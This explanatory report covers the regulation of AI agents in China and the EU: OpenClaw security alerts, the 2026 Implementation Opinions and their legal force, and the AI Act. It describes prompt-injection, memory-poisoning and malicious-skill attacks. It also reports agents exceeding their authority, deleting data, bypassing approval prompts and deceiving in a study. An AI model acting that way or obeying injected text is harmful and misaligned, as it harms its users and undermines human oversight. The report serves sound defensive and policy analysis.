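# Regulating AI agents through authorization limits, traceability and risk controls in China and elsewhere

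## What AI agents do and why governments regulate their actions

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using software tools, with limited human input. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can search a mailbox, edit a spreadsheet, run a program or pay a bill, and it may do several of these in a row before anyone looks at the result. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency makes the same distinction in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), between conventional AI tools that respond to a single prompt and agents that use web browsers, code executors and other programs to act on a user's behalf.

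Governments have therefore begun to regulate what agents do, as well as the text and images AI systems produce. In May 2026 three Chinese ministries issued the Implementation Opinions, the country's first national policy document devoted to agents.

### How an agent works

The core of an agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot access a file or a bank account by itself. A second program, which engineers call a harness, turns some of the model's text into actions.

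Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model produces a short plan and then a tool call, which is a request to other software, in this case to search the mailbox for the invoice. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses the amount and account number in the invoice to produce a second call, to the bank's payment service. The harness runs this call and returns the bank's confirmation to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another call.

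OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread very quickly in early 2026, is a harness of this kind. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon 2026) describes its parts: instructions for breaking a goal into subtasks, protocols for connecting software tools, and a memory of the work so far. Users run OpenClaw on their own machines, choose an AI company's model for it, and give it orders through an ordinary chat app.

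Memory lets an agent carry notes from one session to the next, so the user does not have to explain every preference again. Permissions, the technical rights to perform particular kinds of action on particular resources, limit what its tool calls can do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in a *Case Study* (2026) of OpenClaw, explains that the agent by default inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it. It can open any file that the user can open, including stored keys and tokens that give access to other services. Anyone who takes over the agent gains the same access.

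An agent can also delegate part of a job, along with some of its authority, to sub-agents that each run their own loop. IMDA recommends splitting work between agents with narrow roles, such as one for the calendar and another for coding, so that an attacker who takes over one agent can reach less. But IMDA also lists the complex behaviour of interacting agents among the less predictable risks, and each delegation adds another step between the user's instructions and the final action.

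### Why rules for chatbots miss the harm

The lawyer Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that China's earlier AI regulations focused on content safety, algorithm governance and data protection, and offered only limited guidance on agents. That focus made sense for chatbots, which usually do harm through a reader who believes a false medical claim or passes on a forbidden text. The regulator can require filters, labels and tests of the output, and most of the output's consequences still depend on a person acting on it.

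A content filter can detect little of the harm a tool call might do, because that harm depends on facts outside the text, such as who owns a file, whether the owner agreed to its deletion, and whether a payment is going to the right account. The command that deletes a folder of old drafts looks much like the one that deletes the only copy of a company's accounts, and a payment order contains no offensive words. A company can correct a bad answer, but a deleted file may be permanently lost before anyone reviews the deletion.

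Press reports from early 2026 give examples of harm involving AI agents. *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records the unintended deletion of a user's emails and hard-drive data. Another entry, *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026), covers Chinese users who received unexpectedly high bills because the agent kept running. Each request to the model costs a little, and nobody had told the agent when to stop, so the bills could grow even if no single step was wrong. The monitor draws on news stories and uses AI to generate its summaries, so these entries illustrate types of harm but do not show how common they are.

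Older law covers some of the harms agents cause. For example, a leak of personal data can breach data protection law whether a person or an agent caused it. The gap in coverage is widest where an agent damages its own user's files, money or machines without producing any text that a content rule forbids.

### Three basic failures

An agent may misread its instructions. China's National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team (CNCERT) listed this among the dangers of OpenClaw in a March 2026 alert, which Huanqiu reproduces in *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示* (2026). CNCERT warned that the agent could misunderstand a user and wipe emails or core production data. An alert for industrial companies, which Huanqiu also published, describes a less obvious case in which the agent misinterprets an order, calls an export or publishing function, and puts confidential process data on the open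 internet. Neither case requires an attacker, and in both the agent has technical permission to do what it does. IMDA suggests testing an agent by asking it to clean up a folder and checking that it pauses, shows a preview and waits for approval before it deletes anything.

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the user's request and the content the agent reads reach the model as one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which instructions come from the user. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, reported an example from CNCERT in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may expose the system keys on its user's device.

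Such an attack can unfold over time when an agent has memory. In an example from IMDA, an attacker plants two instructions in that memory. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place whenever the agent prepares a financial report, and the second is to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks like sensible office practice. When the user asks for a financial report weeks later, the agent gathers the data and sends it outside the company.

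Attackers can also use skills, the files of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. Concordia AI's newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers built SkillJect, a system that hides malicious code in a skill's helper scripts and adds innocent-looking instructions to its documentation that trigger those scripts. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for crude direct injection. A filter that looks for openly malicious wording would be a poor defence against it.

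In the remaining type of failure, an agent exceeds its authority to finish a task, taking a step that nobody allowed. This can happen without a misunderstanding or an attacker. For example, software may let an agent read every folder on a computer when its user meant it to read only one. If the agent opens the others, it breaks no technical barrier, but it crosses its authorization boundary, the limit of what it may do on someone's behalf. The law, the user or the owner of a system can set this boundary.

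It is harder to say how often agents do this. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile placed ten frontier models in dilemmas where only a malicious action would complete the task. Eight of the models misbehaved at rates above 65%, aisafetychina reports, and stronger reasoning shifted the misconduct from strategic deception to open rule-breaking without reducing it. Because the researchers deliberately left no honest way to succeed, the figure is weak evidence of how agents behave on ordinary tasks, but it is a reason to distrust limits that exist only as written instructions to the model. IMDA similarly warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a prompt that tells it to ask for approval, and recommends building the approval step into the surrounding system where possible.

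### OpenClaw and the Chinese warnings

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it took its present name, and in China, using it became known as "raising a lobster", after its red logo. Gordon reports that on a Friday in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it on their laptops. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu all adopted OpenClaw or a spinoff in their cloud businesses. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan to one-person companies. Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan to install the program in customers' homes, and charged again to remove it if customers became nervous about using it.

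China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had already said on 5 February that it had found users running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings. According to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, the ministry did not ban the software but told organisations to audit their exposure to the public internet and strengthen identity checks.

On March 10, CNCERT warned that the default security settings were extremely fragile and that an attacker who found a way in could easily gain full control of the machine. MIIT's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" on March 11, a date confirmed by Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) gives the full list, which covers four settings: office work, software operations, personal assistance and financial trading. In trading, the risks include wrong trades caused by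 poisoned memory and repeated orders from an agent without a circuit breaker. Under the list, users should grant only the permissions a task needs, require a second confirmation or human approval before an agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings, and never switch off detailed logs.

State bodies got stricter treatment. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* cites a Bloomberg report that the central government warned agencies and state enterprises not to install the program on office computers. The headline's "bans" is stronger than the warning the article describes.

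The most detailed figures came on 13 March from the national network security notification centre, under the Ministry of Public Security. Huanqiu's *极易成为网络攻击重点目标 “养龙虾”要警惕这五类安全风险* (2026) reports them in full. The centre counted more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations on the internet worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China. By default, OpenClaw accepted connections from any outside address and required no account login. Of 3,016 skills on the public marketplace ClawHub, 336 contained malicious code. The centre also warned that agents were prone to exceed their permissions and disregard their users' instructions, but gave no cases or rate for this.

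On 17 March the Ministry of State Security followed with a safety manual for users, which MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026) summarises. Five days later CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China issued guidelines for enterprises, cloud providers and developers as well as individuals. Cui (2026) reports in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that cloud providers were to assess security and strengthen their hosts' baseline protection.

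Much of the advice nevertheless relied on users to protect themselves. People who queued in Shenzhen for help installing OpenClaw are unlikely to inspect a skill's source code or set up a virtual machine. Such advice helps companies with security departments far more than it helps individual users such as retirees.

The OpenClaw episode probably made an existing plan more urgent, but the evidence does not support calling it the sole cause of the policy that followed. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* holds that a backlash from so-called "lobster victims" prompted regulators to act, and Concordia AI also sees a move from ad-hoc warnings to more systematic governance. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, gave a different background in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative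 Development* (2026). The CAC official mentioned phone assistants and cloud-based agents but not OpenClaw, and presented the Opinions as part of the "AI+" programme of August 2025, which aims for adoption of agents and similar applications above 70% by 2027. Still, the risks the official listed (privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control) are close to those in the March alerts.

The craze had faded by September because difficult installation and high running costs put people off, according to Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026). Officials remained concerned, and that month the Ministry of State Security again urged careful authorization, strict permission limits and the prompt stopping of agents that overstep, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026).

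### What a government can use, and what it has to ask

Security alerts are a government's quickest response, but among the weakest. A policy document such as the Implementation Opinions sets goals and direction for ministries and companies, often without penalties of its own. A technical standard specifies how to build or test a product, and it binds a company only where a law, contract or regulator requires compliance. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has proposed eight new standards for agents in a report that identifies 11 threats to agents' perception, planning, memory and action.

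A binding rule creates duties that officials can enforce under a regulator's existing powers. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued one on AI companions that forbids virtual-partner services for minors. A statute is passed by the legislature and can create new duties, powers and penalties across the whole economy. Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster* notes that China has no statute comparable to the European Union's AI Act. Three groups of Chinese scholars have drafted one, but articles in state media argued in April 2026 that it was too early for such a law. Court liability applies after damage occurs, when the injured party sues and a judge decides who pays, even if no rule mentions agents.

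Whichever of these a government chooses, overseeing an agent requires knowing who is acting, with whose permission, what was done, and who can stop it. Suppose the electricity invoice was forged and the money went to a thief. If the agent logged in with its owner's password, the bank cannot tell whether the agent or its owner made the payment. IMDA therefore advises giving agents their own accounts and credentials. A credential is digital proof, such as a signed token, of who an agent is or what it may do.

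The owner asked for a payment but hardly agreed to pay a stranger. Permission is even less clear in a shared chat channel, where OpenClaw may accept orders from any participant. To find out what happened, an investigator needs an action log, a time-ordered record of what the agent was told, decided and did. By default, OpenClaw keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. If a second forged invoice is already in the mailbox, someone must be able to stop the agent before it pays again, using a control that the agent cannot reach or alter.

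## What China's 2026 policy on AI agents says and what legal force it has

The CAC, MIIT and the NDRC, China's planning agency, jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on 8 May 2026. The full title refers to the "standardized application" and "innovative development" of agents. The consultancy Trivium China, in *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), describes this pairing of faster development with stronger security as a familiar approach.

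The ministries define agents as intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The definition is broad. It does not require a language model, and it includes robots, which the ministries call "embodied agents" and want to clean hotels and handle hazardous materials. It also does not specify how much a system must do unprompted to count as autonomous. This vagueness has little effect on companies while no fine depends on the definition, but a regulator who used it in a binding rule would have to settle the borderline cases.

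### Mostly a plan for spreading agents

The Opinions serve the "AI+" programme's target of over 70% adoption by 2027. The State Council, China's central government, also set a target of over 90% by 2030. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners quoted in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, reads the timing as a push towards the 70% target, since 2026 falls between the programme's launch and its first deadline.

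China's progress toward its official target is hard to tell. In November 2026 Xinhua cited survey data showing that the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. The target also counts smart devices, so the survey figures can't be compared directly with it. The same article cites a global KPMG survey in which 88% of companies had built agents into their systems but only 24% were getting a return on the investment.

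Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates all 38 items of the policy. Ten items (5 to 14) come under the heading on security. The other 28 mainly promote agents: four deal with technology and standards, 19 describe application scenarios, and five concern open-source projects, software stores, pilot schemes and exports. The headings only roughly separate promotion from restraint. Item 2, on developer tools, is outside the security section but calls for software that can detect, block and reverse an agent's non-compliant behaviour. Item 12, under security, calls for a bigger market in testing, consulting and certification, which is partly industrial policy.

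The 19 scenarios range from scientific research to farm machinery. Several would put agents where a mistake could do serious harm. The ministries want agents that help approve credit, propose treatment plans, dispatch electricity, review evidence for courts and assist officials with administrative approvals. Under "information services" they also want agents for content moderation and "public opinion guidance". The Chinese state is therefore a prospective user of agents as well as their regulator, and some of the uses it promotes are likely to fall in the "sensitive sectors" for which item 11 foresees the strictest oversight. The ministries address this tension by proceeding in stages. The Chinese text that Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, prints beside its translation includes the phrase 先易后难 (easy things first and hard ones later).

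The commentary accompanying Geopolitechs' translation sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts think American fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can impose computing quotas, credit limits and shutdowns. Those limits work only if somebody sets them, so the wording of the ten security items matters.

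### What the ministries require and what they want explored

Item 6 comes closest to a rule. It calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions the agent may make alone. It also demands that users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and that agents stay within their authorization. The sentence containing these last demands does not include the words "where possible" or mention future study.

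But the sentence in item 6 does not specify who must ensure this. Chinese policy documents often leave out the grammatical subject, and many sentences in the passages that Sinocism prints open with a bare verb such as "strengthen" (加强) or "develop" (发展). When an agent overspends, a model company, the maker of the harness, a phone manufacturer and an employer may all be involved, and a court or an inspector could not tell from item 6 which of them had failed.

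Other firm wording in the policy also sets aims for officials. Under item 5, they are to "prevent" agents from using data advantages or human-like behaviour to spread harmful values or exploit people, and to guard against addiction and emotional dependence among minors and the elderly. Under item 10, they should also prevent automated attacks, fraud and privacy violations. China Policy's digest of Caixin's reporting describes agents as "barred from" the conduct in item 5, which makes a policy aim sound like a prohibition that already binds companies.

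Much of the remaining security text assigns work to researchers, officials and industry bodies. In item 7, the ministries call for work to "explore" using blockchain and related technologies to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable, and only in key application scenarios. This provision does not require any company to keep an action log, although commentators often list traceability among the policy's main features. Item 8 calls for security testing methods to be "studied" and an evaluation system to be "explored". Item 9 proposes exploring a shared warning system for the software components that agents depend on. Item 4, which is outside the security part, proposes exploring platforms where agents could be registered and given digital identities.

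The policy is slightly firmer on standards. Item 3 supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which would bind companies once regulators adopted them. The ministries encourage companies to comply with other standards.

Still, in Chinese administration "explore" commonly means that ministries and local governments may run pilots before anyone commits to a national rule. Beijing responded with ten measures for agents from its planning commission and three other agencies, which Science and Technology Daily reported in October 2026. Several months after the national policy, these measures also call for the city to "explore" a tiered supervision system for agents. The financial support was much more definite. A city official promised up to 30 million yuan for eligible projects, including computing facilities and software upgrades.

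### The two places that mention consequences

No item in the Opinions sets a fine, and none gives a regulator a new power to investigate. Two items nevertheless refer to consequences.

Under Item 11, the CAC and the relevant sector regulators are to decide where agents may be used in sensitive sectors and key industries, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". Filing means registering a product with a regulator, often with test results. Because of the quoted condition, an official who wants to recall an agent must find the authority in another text. For consumer products, Article 33 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law lets officials order a business to recall goods or stop a service when a defect endangers people or property. An agent that repeatedly empties its users' bank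 accounts might qualify, but the article would be harder to apply to one that a hospital or factory built for its own staff. Geopolitechs predicts that agents in finance, medicine and government will face much stricter filing, auditing and liability requirements. This is plausible, but regulators must first specify which uses they mean.

The disciplinary measures in item 14 belong to a voluntary scheme. Industry organisations are to evaluate the creditworthiness of companies that make or distribute agents, and companies are to face "lawful disciplinary actions" for technology abuse, induced consumption, false advertising and concealing defects. "Lawful" again refers to other legislation. For example, the Advertising Law already imposes fines for false advertising, whether or not a company has joined a credit scheme. If no other law forbids the conduct, an industry body can at most lower a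 company's rating or expel it as a member.

### Where "opinions" stand in Chinese law

The ministries could not have set a fine in this document because it ranks too low in China's legal hierarchy. Statutes, which the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass, rank below only the constitution. Administrative regulations, which the State Council issues, come next, followed by departmental rules, which one or more ministries issue through a formal procedure that ends in a signed order. Ministry opinions such as this document rank lower still. Chinese lawyers class them as normative documents, along with notices and guidelines.

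Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a document's power to create penalties depends on this ranking. Article 16 forbids normative documents from creating administrative penalties. A departmental rule may create a warning, a public reprimand or a modest fine where no higher law covers the conduct. The State Council generally caps such fines at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where the conduct harms life, health or financial security, and higher fines need its approval. These caps do not apply to statutes. Similarly, under the Administrative Licensing Law, ministries cannot create a new licence through a rule or opinions. That helps to explain why Chinese AI regulation relies so heavily on filing, although a filing that includes tests before release can feel much like a licence to a company.

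The policy's legal rank also matters in court. Chinese judges base their decisions in administrative cases on statutes and regulations, and use departmental rules as a reference. A company that challenges a regulator's decision can ask the court to review the normative document the regulator relied on. A regulator that punished a company solely for breaching item 6 would therefore have a weak case.

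The Opinions can still have practical effect. Wang describes their audience as governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the major platform companies, which now have a framework for pilots, testing and rollout. These bodies have reasons to comply that do not depend on fines. Local officials answer to the ministries above them, and platform companies need regulators' goodwill for their next products. The three ministries also plan to monitor and evaluate progress, but the indicators they announced concern the "development" of agents, which could reward rapid adoption more than restraint.

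The state can act forcefully when a statute empowers it to. Just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, China's foreign investment security review office blocked a foreign acquisition of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, as China Policy notes. The office relied on investment law, which is not specific to agents.

### The binding law that already reaches agents

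Several older laws do carry penalties, and they apply to agents because they cover networks, personal data or services in general.

The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, which include most organisations running an online service, to protect their systems against intrusion and data leaks. A company that put an OpenClaw agent on a public server without a login, as the program's default settings allowed, could breach this duty even if no one attacked the server. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised the penalties. For an ordinary breach, regulators issue a warning and an order to correct it, and may add a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The fine rises to as much as 500,000 yuan if the operator refuses to correct the problem or the breach endangers network security. A breach that causes a large data leak can bring a fine of up to 2 million yuan, and one that disables the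 main functions of critical infrastructure can bring a fine of up to 10 million. Responsible managers face separate fines.

The same amendments put AI into the Cybersecurity Law for the first time. The new article commits the state to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, but it imposes no specific duty on companies. Penalties require a document with sufficient legal rank, but even a statute can set only general goals, as a policy document can.

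The Personal Information Protection Law poses the greater financial risk to companies whose agents read mailboxes, calendars and chats. It requires a legal basis, often consent, for each use of personal data. When consent is the basis, sensitive data such as bank details requires separate consent. People also have the right to refuse a decision that significantly affects them if an organisation makes it solely by automated means. In serious cases regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover and suspend its business. The law exempts individuals who handle data for personal or household purposes. A user who lets an agent sort family photographs therefore faces little legal risk, but the company that receives the photographs on its servers is not exempt.

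The Interim Measures for generative AI services, a departmental rule in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They cover most consumer agents, because these are built on language models. Providers must deal with illegal content and protect users' data, and services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. The measures refer mainly to the statutes above for penalties. Where those statutes do not specify a penalty, regulators can warn a provider, reprimand it publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The measures do not cover AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the public, which excludes many of the agents now used inside Chinese companies.

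Filing already covers AI products that act, as well as models. Science and Technology Daily reports that Beijing had filed 259 large models and registered 195 AI products by October 2026, and that phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and ByteDance's Doubao were among those that had completed a filing. The newspaper also reports that, in this year's campaign against abuses of AI applications, Beijing officials took action against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and removed 92,800 pieces of unlawful information. These figures suggest that enforcement is concentrated on content, and they do not show how many cases, if any, involved an agent that had exceeded its permissions.

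The April 2026 rules on AI companions, which are a departmental rule, are narrower and cover only services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. These include virtual partners, which the rules forbid for minors. The rules do not cover an agent that books trains unless its maker also gives it a personality meant to form a bond with the user. The State Council's ceilings limit any fine based on the companion rules alone, so heavier penalties would again come from the statutes, for example if a companion service misused the intimate data that users confide to it.

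China has a more specific way to regulate agents that come preinstalled on a phone. Its Telecommunications Regulations, issued by the State Council, require a network-access licence for telephones and other terminals that connect to the public network. On 6 November 2026 MIIT published a notice adapting the licensing process to phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. Xinhua reports that the notice introduces a risk assessment, improves device testing and tightens the management of permission calls. A manufacturer that adds an agent later through an online update must first prepare an upgrade plan, submit it to expert review and consult on it. People's Daily Online's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) compares the change to requiring a certificate before starting a job. A notice ranks no higher than opinions do, but a phone cannot lawfully go on sale without this licence, which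 gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to comply than most fines would.

These laws apply to an agent when a case involves a neglected security duty, misused data, unlawful content or an unlicensed device. None of them makes it an offence in itself for an agent to exceed what its user authorized. If an agent with properly granted access and sound security misreads an order and deletes a company's only copy of its accounts, the company may have a civil claim, but a regulator would struggle to find a provision that penalizes the deletion. The firmest sentence in the Opinions therefore addresses conduct for which Chinese administrative law has no direct penalty.

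### The mistaken date of 15 July

Geopolitechs' translation of the Opinions' 38 items has no effective date and does not sort agents into three fixed levels of automation. The lack of a date is unsurprising because the Opinions create no offence. According to some English-language summaries, the Opinions do set three such levels and became enforceable on 15 July 2026, the date the companion rules took effect.

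The two documents are easy to mix up because they appeared about a month apart, the CAC was involved in both, and item 5 of the Opinions, like the companion rules, addresses emotional dependence. The "levels" are probably a misreading of item 6, which sorts an agent's decisions into three categories. The same agent may choose a search term alone, ask before making a payment, and leave the signing of a contract to its user. A grading of agents by autonomy, like the one engineers use for self-driving cars, would instead assign each product to a level.

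A company that made this error might spend its compliance budget classifying its product under a scale that does not exist, and overlook the Personal Information Protection Law, under which it could be fined 5% of its turnover.

### Whether China should have a general AI law

A statute could supply what the Opinions lack. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The 2025 plan replaced that entry with a looser reference to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. According to China Policy's summary, the 2026 plan calls for faster progress on such legislation, together with laws on common elements such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on key application scenarios. That wording allows for a single comprehensive law, but it fits a series of narrower laws at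 least as well.

Supporters of a general law can argue from the ranking described above that only a statute can attach large fines to conduct existing statutes do not cover, and that ministries cannot create a licence for high-risk agents by themselves. A model law from scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of several academic drafts, proposes a "negative list" of AI activities that need a permit, with lighter requirements for everything else. A statute could also settle who is in charge. Agents now concern the CAC, MIIT, the police, the market regulator and every ministry whose sector uses them, and a company may have to satisfy several at once.

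The main argument for waiting is that AI products are changing rapidly. Wang makes this argument and says that "small-incision" legislation, meaning short laws or rules aimed at one problem, can deal with the typical risks. Policy documents and later laws would then consolidate the legal questions that different products share. The companion rules fit this pattern because regulators identified a specific harm and had binding rules in force within months. A law drafted in 2023, when public debate was about chatbots, might well have included little on tool calls or permissions.

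The argument about speed is persuasive against a detailed code, but weaker against a short provision on who must keep an agent within its user's authorization and what happens if they fail, because that duty does not depend on how any particular model works. The legislature could add such a provision to an existing statute, or the State Council could issue a regulation, without first resolving the other issues a general AI law would have to cover.

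## Which laws, guidance and standards programmes cover agents outside China

The European Union already has the kind of general AI statute that China has put off. The United States, Singapore and the United Kingdom have so far dealt with agents mostly through guidance, technical standards work, and older laws such as those on personal data and consumer protection. In all four places, most of what officials have written specifically about agents is voluntary, and the fines come from much broader laws.

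### How an agent falls under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that supply an AI system or model, and on deployers, the organisations that use a system. A provider outside the EU has the same duties if it sells its system there. Someone who runs an agent for private purposes does not count as a deployer.

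The EU's AI Act does not define an AI agent. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives its official reading in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for companies. It holds that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them. An agent usually contains a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks. It also counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

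Since July 2026, the Act has briefly mentioned agents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to add a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The last code covers other emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The code helps define which systems an assessment body may examine, but it places no duty on the maker of an agent.

Some provisions of the EU AI Act apply regardless of an agent's purpose. Article 5 prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The Commission notes that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design. Under Article 50, a provider whose agent interacts with people must make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

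The much heavier duties for high-risk systems depend on the agent's purpose. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Annex I lists product safety laws, such as those on medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, while one that books their trains is not, even if both run on the same model and have the same permissions.

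The July amendment narrowed the product category. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, but the legislators explained that functions serving only user assistance, automation or convenience do not count. An agent that orders supplies for a hospital scanner does not become high-risk just because it runs inside the scanner.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because their providers may name no sensitive use. If a company sells an agent for "office work" and an employer uses it to rank applicants, the employer has changed the intended purpose. Under Article 25, it can then become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties, even though it may have no access to the model and little understanding of the harness. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, and the July amendment added a fine for failing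 to do so. But the original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use can shift much of the burden to the customer.

The Act also regulates the general-purpose models that agents run on. Providers must document these models and give information to the companies that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is classified this way, and that the EU's code of practice for model providers includes agentic use in the risk assessment. These duties apply to the model provider even when another company builds the agent.

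The AI Act largely exempts free and open-source systems, such as the agent OpenClaw, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 50 could apply to OpenClaw because it interacts with its users, though the requirement to tell people they are dealing with AI would add little for those who installed the agent themselves. The company that supplies the model has its own duties. A business that used OpenClaw to screen applicants would have extensive duties once the high-risk rules apply. If OpenClaw deleted its owner's emails, however, probably nobody would have breached the AI Act, and Chinese administrative law has much the same gap.

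### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcement. National enforcement started unevenly. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that a member state can enforce the Act only after it has set up its market surveillance authority.

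Article 50 requires systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Providers that had such a system on the market before 2 August 2026 had an extra four months, until 2 December, to meet this requirement.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The amending regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. The legislators said they postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards for compliance and the national supervisory bodies were not ready on time. The postponed duties include human oversight and record-keeping, which are also central to the aims of China's Implementation Opinions.

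A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The exemption for existing systems is difficult to apply to agents because a provider may replace the model or add tools every few months. Regulators will have to decide which of these updates count as a significant change.

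The maximum fines are large. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the consolidated articles:

- For a prohibited practice, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.
- For breaches of the high-risk or transparency duties, up to €15 million or 3%.
- For giving authorities incorrect or misleading information, up to €7.5 million or 1%.

The limit is the higher of the two figures for a big company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million for failing to disclose that customers were talking to an agent, while a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could pay up to €150,000. The Commission can separately fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

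The AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include an AI company's own agent. National authorities supervise most others, such as an agent that a European start-up builds on another company's model. Under the July amendment, AI Office officials can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to preserve data. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including provisions not on the ordinary list of fines.

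### Whether the Act fits agents

Critics doubt that a law drafted mostly for other kinds of AI can deal with agents. Nair (2026), in *The EU Published Three Transparency Documents in Six Weeks*, argues that the Commission gave clear advice on chatbots, deepfakes and content marking but left agents "structurally invisible". According to Nair's headline, none of the three documents mentions agents.

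AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, contradicts this in *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. According to AAIF, the guidance on Article 50 of the Act gives AI agents and chatbots as examples of systems that must disclose what they are. The European Commission (2026) issued this non-binding guidance on 20 July to help authorities and companies apply the article. In its *EU AI Act Update*, Stephenson Harwood still expects the guidance to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

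The dispute about wording matters little in practice, since the Commission's help desk confirms that Article 50 covers agents that interact with people or generate content. A more serious problem is that disclosure does little to control what agents do. A customer can learn from a label that software made a refund decision, but labelling does not prevent an agent from paying a forged invoice. The people affected by an agent's actions may also never talk to it.

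Another mismatch is that the Act mostly sorts systems by the field they are meant to work in, while the damage an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions, such as whether it can delete files or move money. An agent with full access to a small firm's bank account may trigger none of the duties the Act sets for high-risk systems, while one that can only read CVs and recommend candidates may trigger many.

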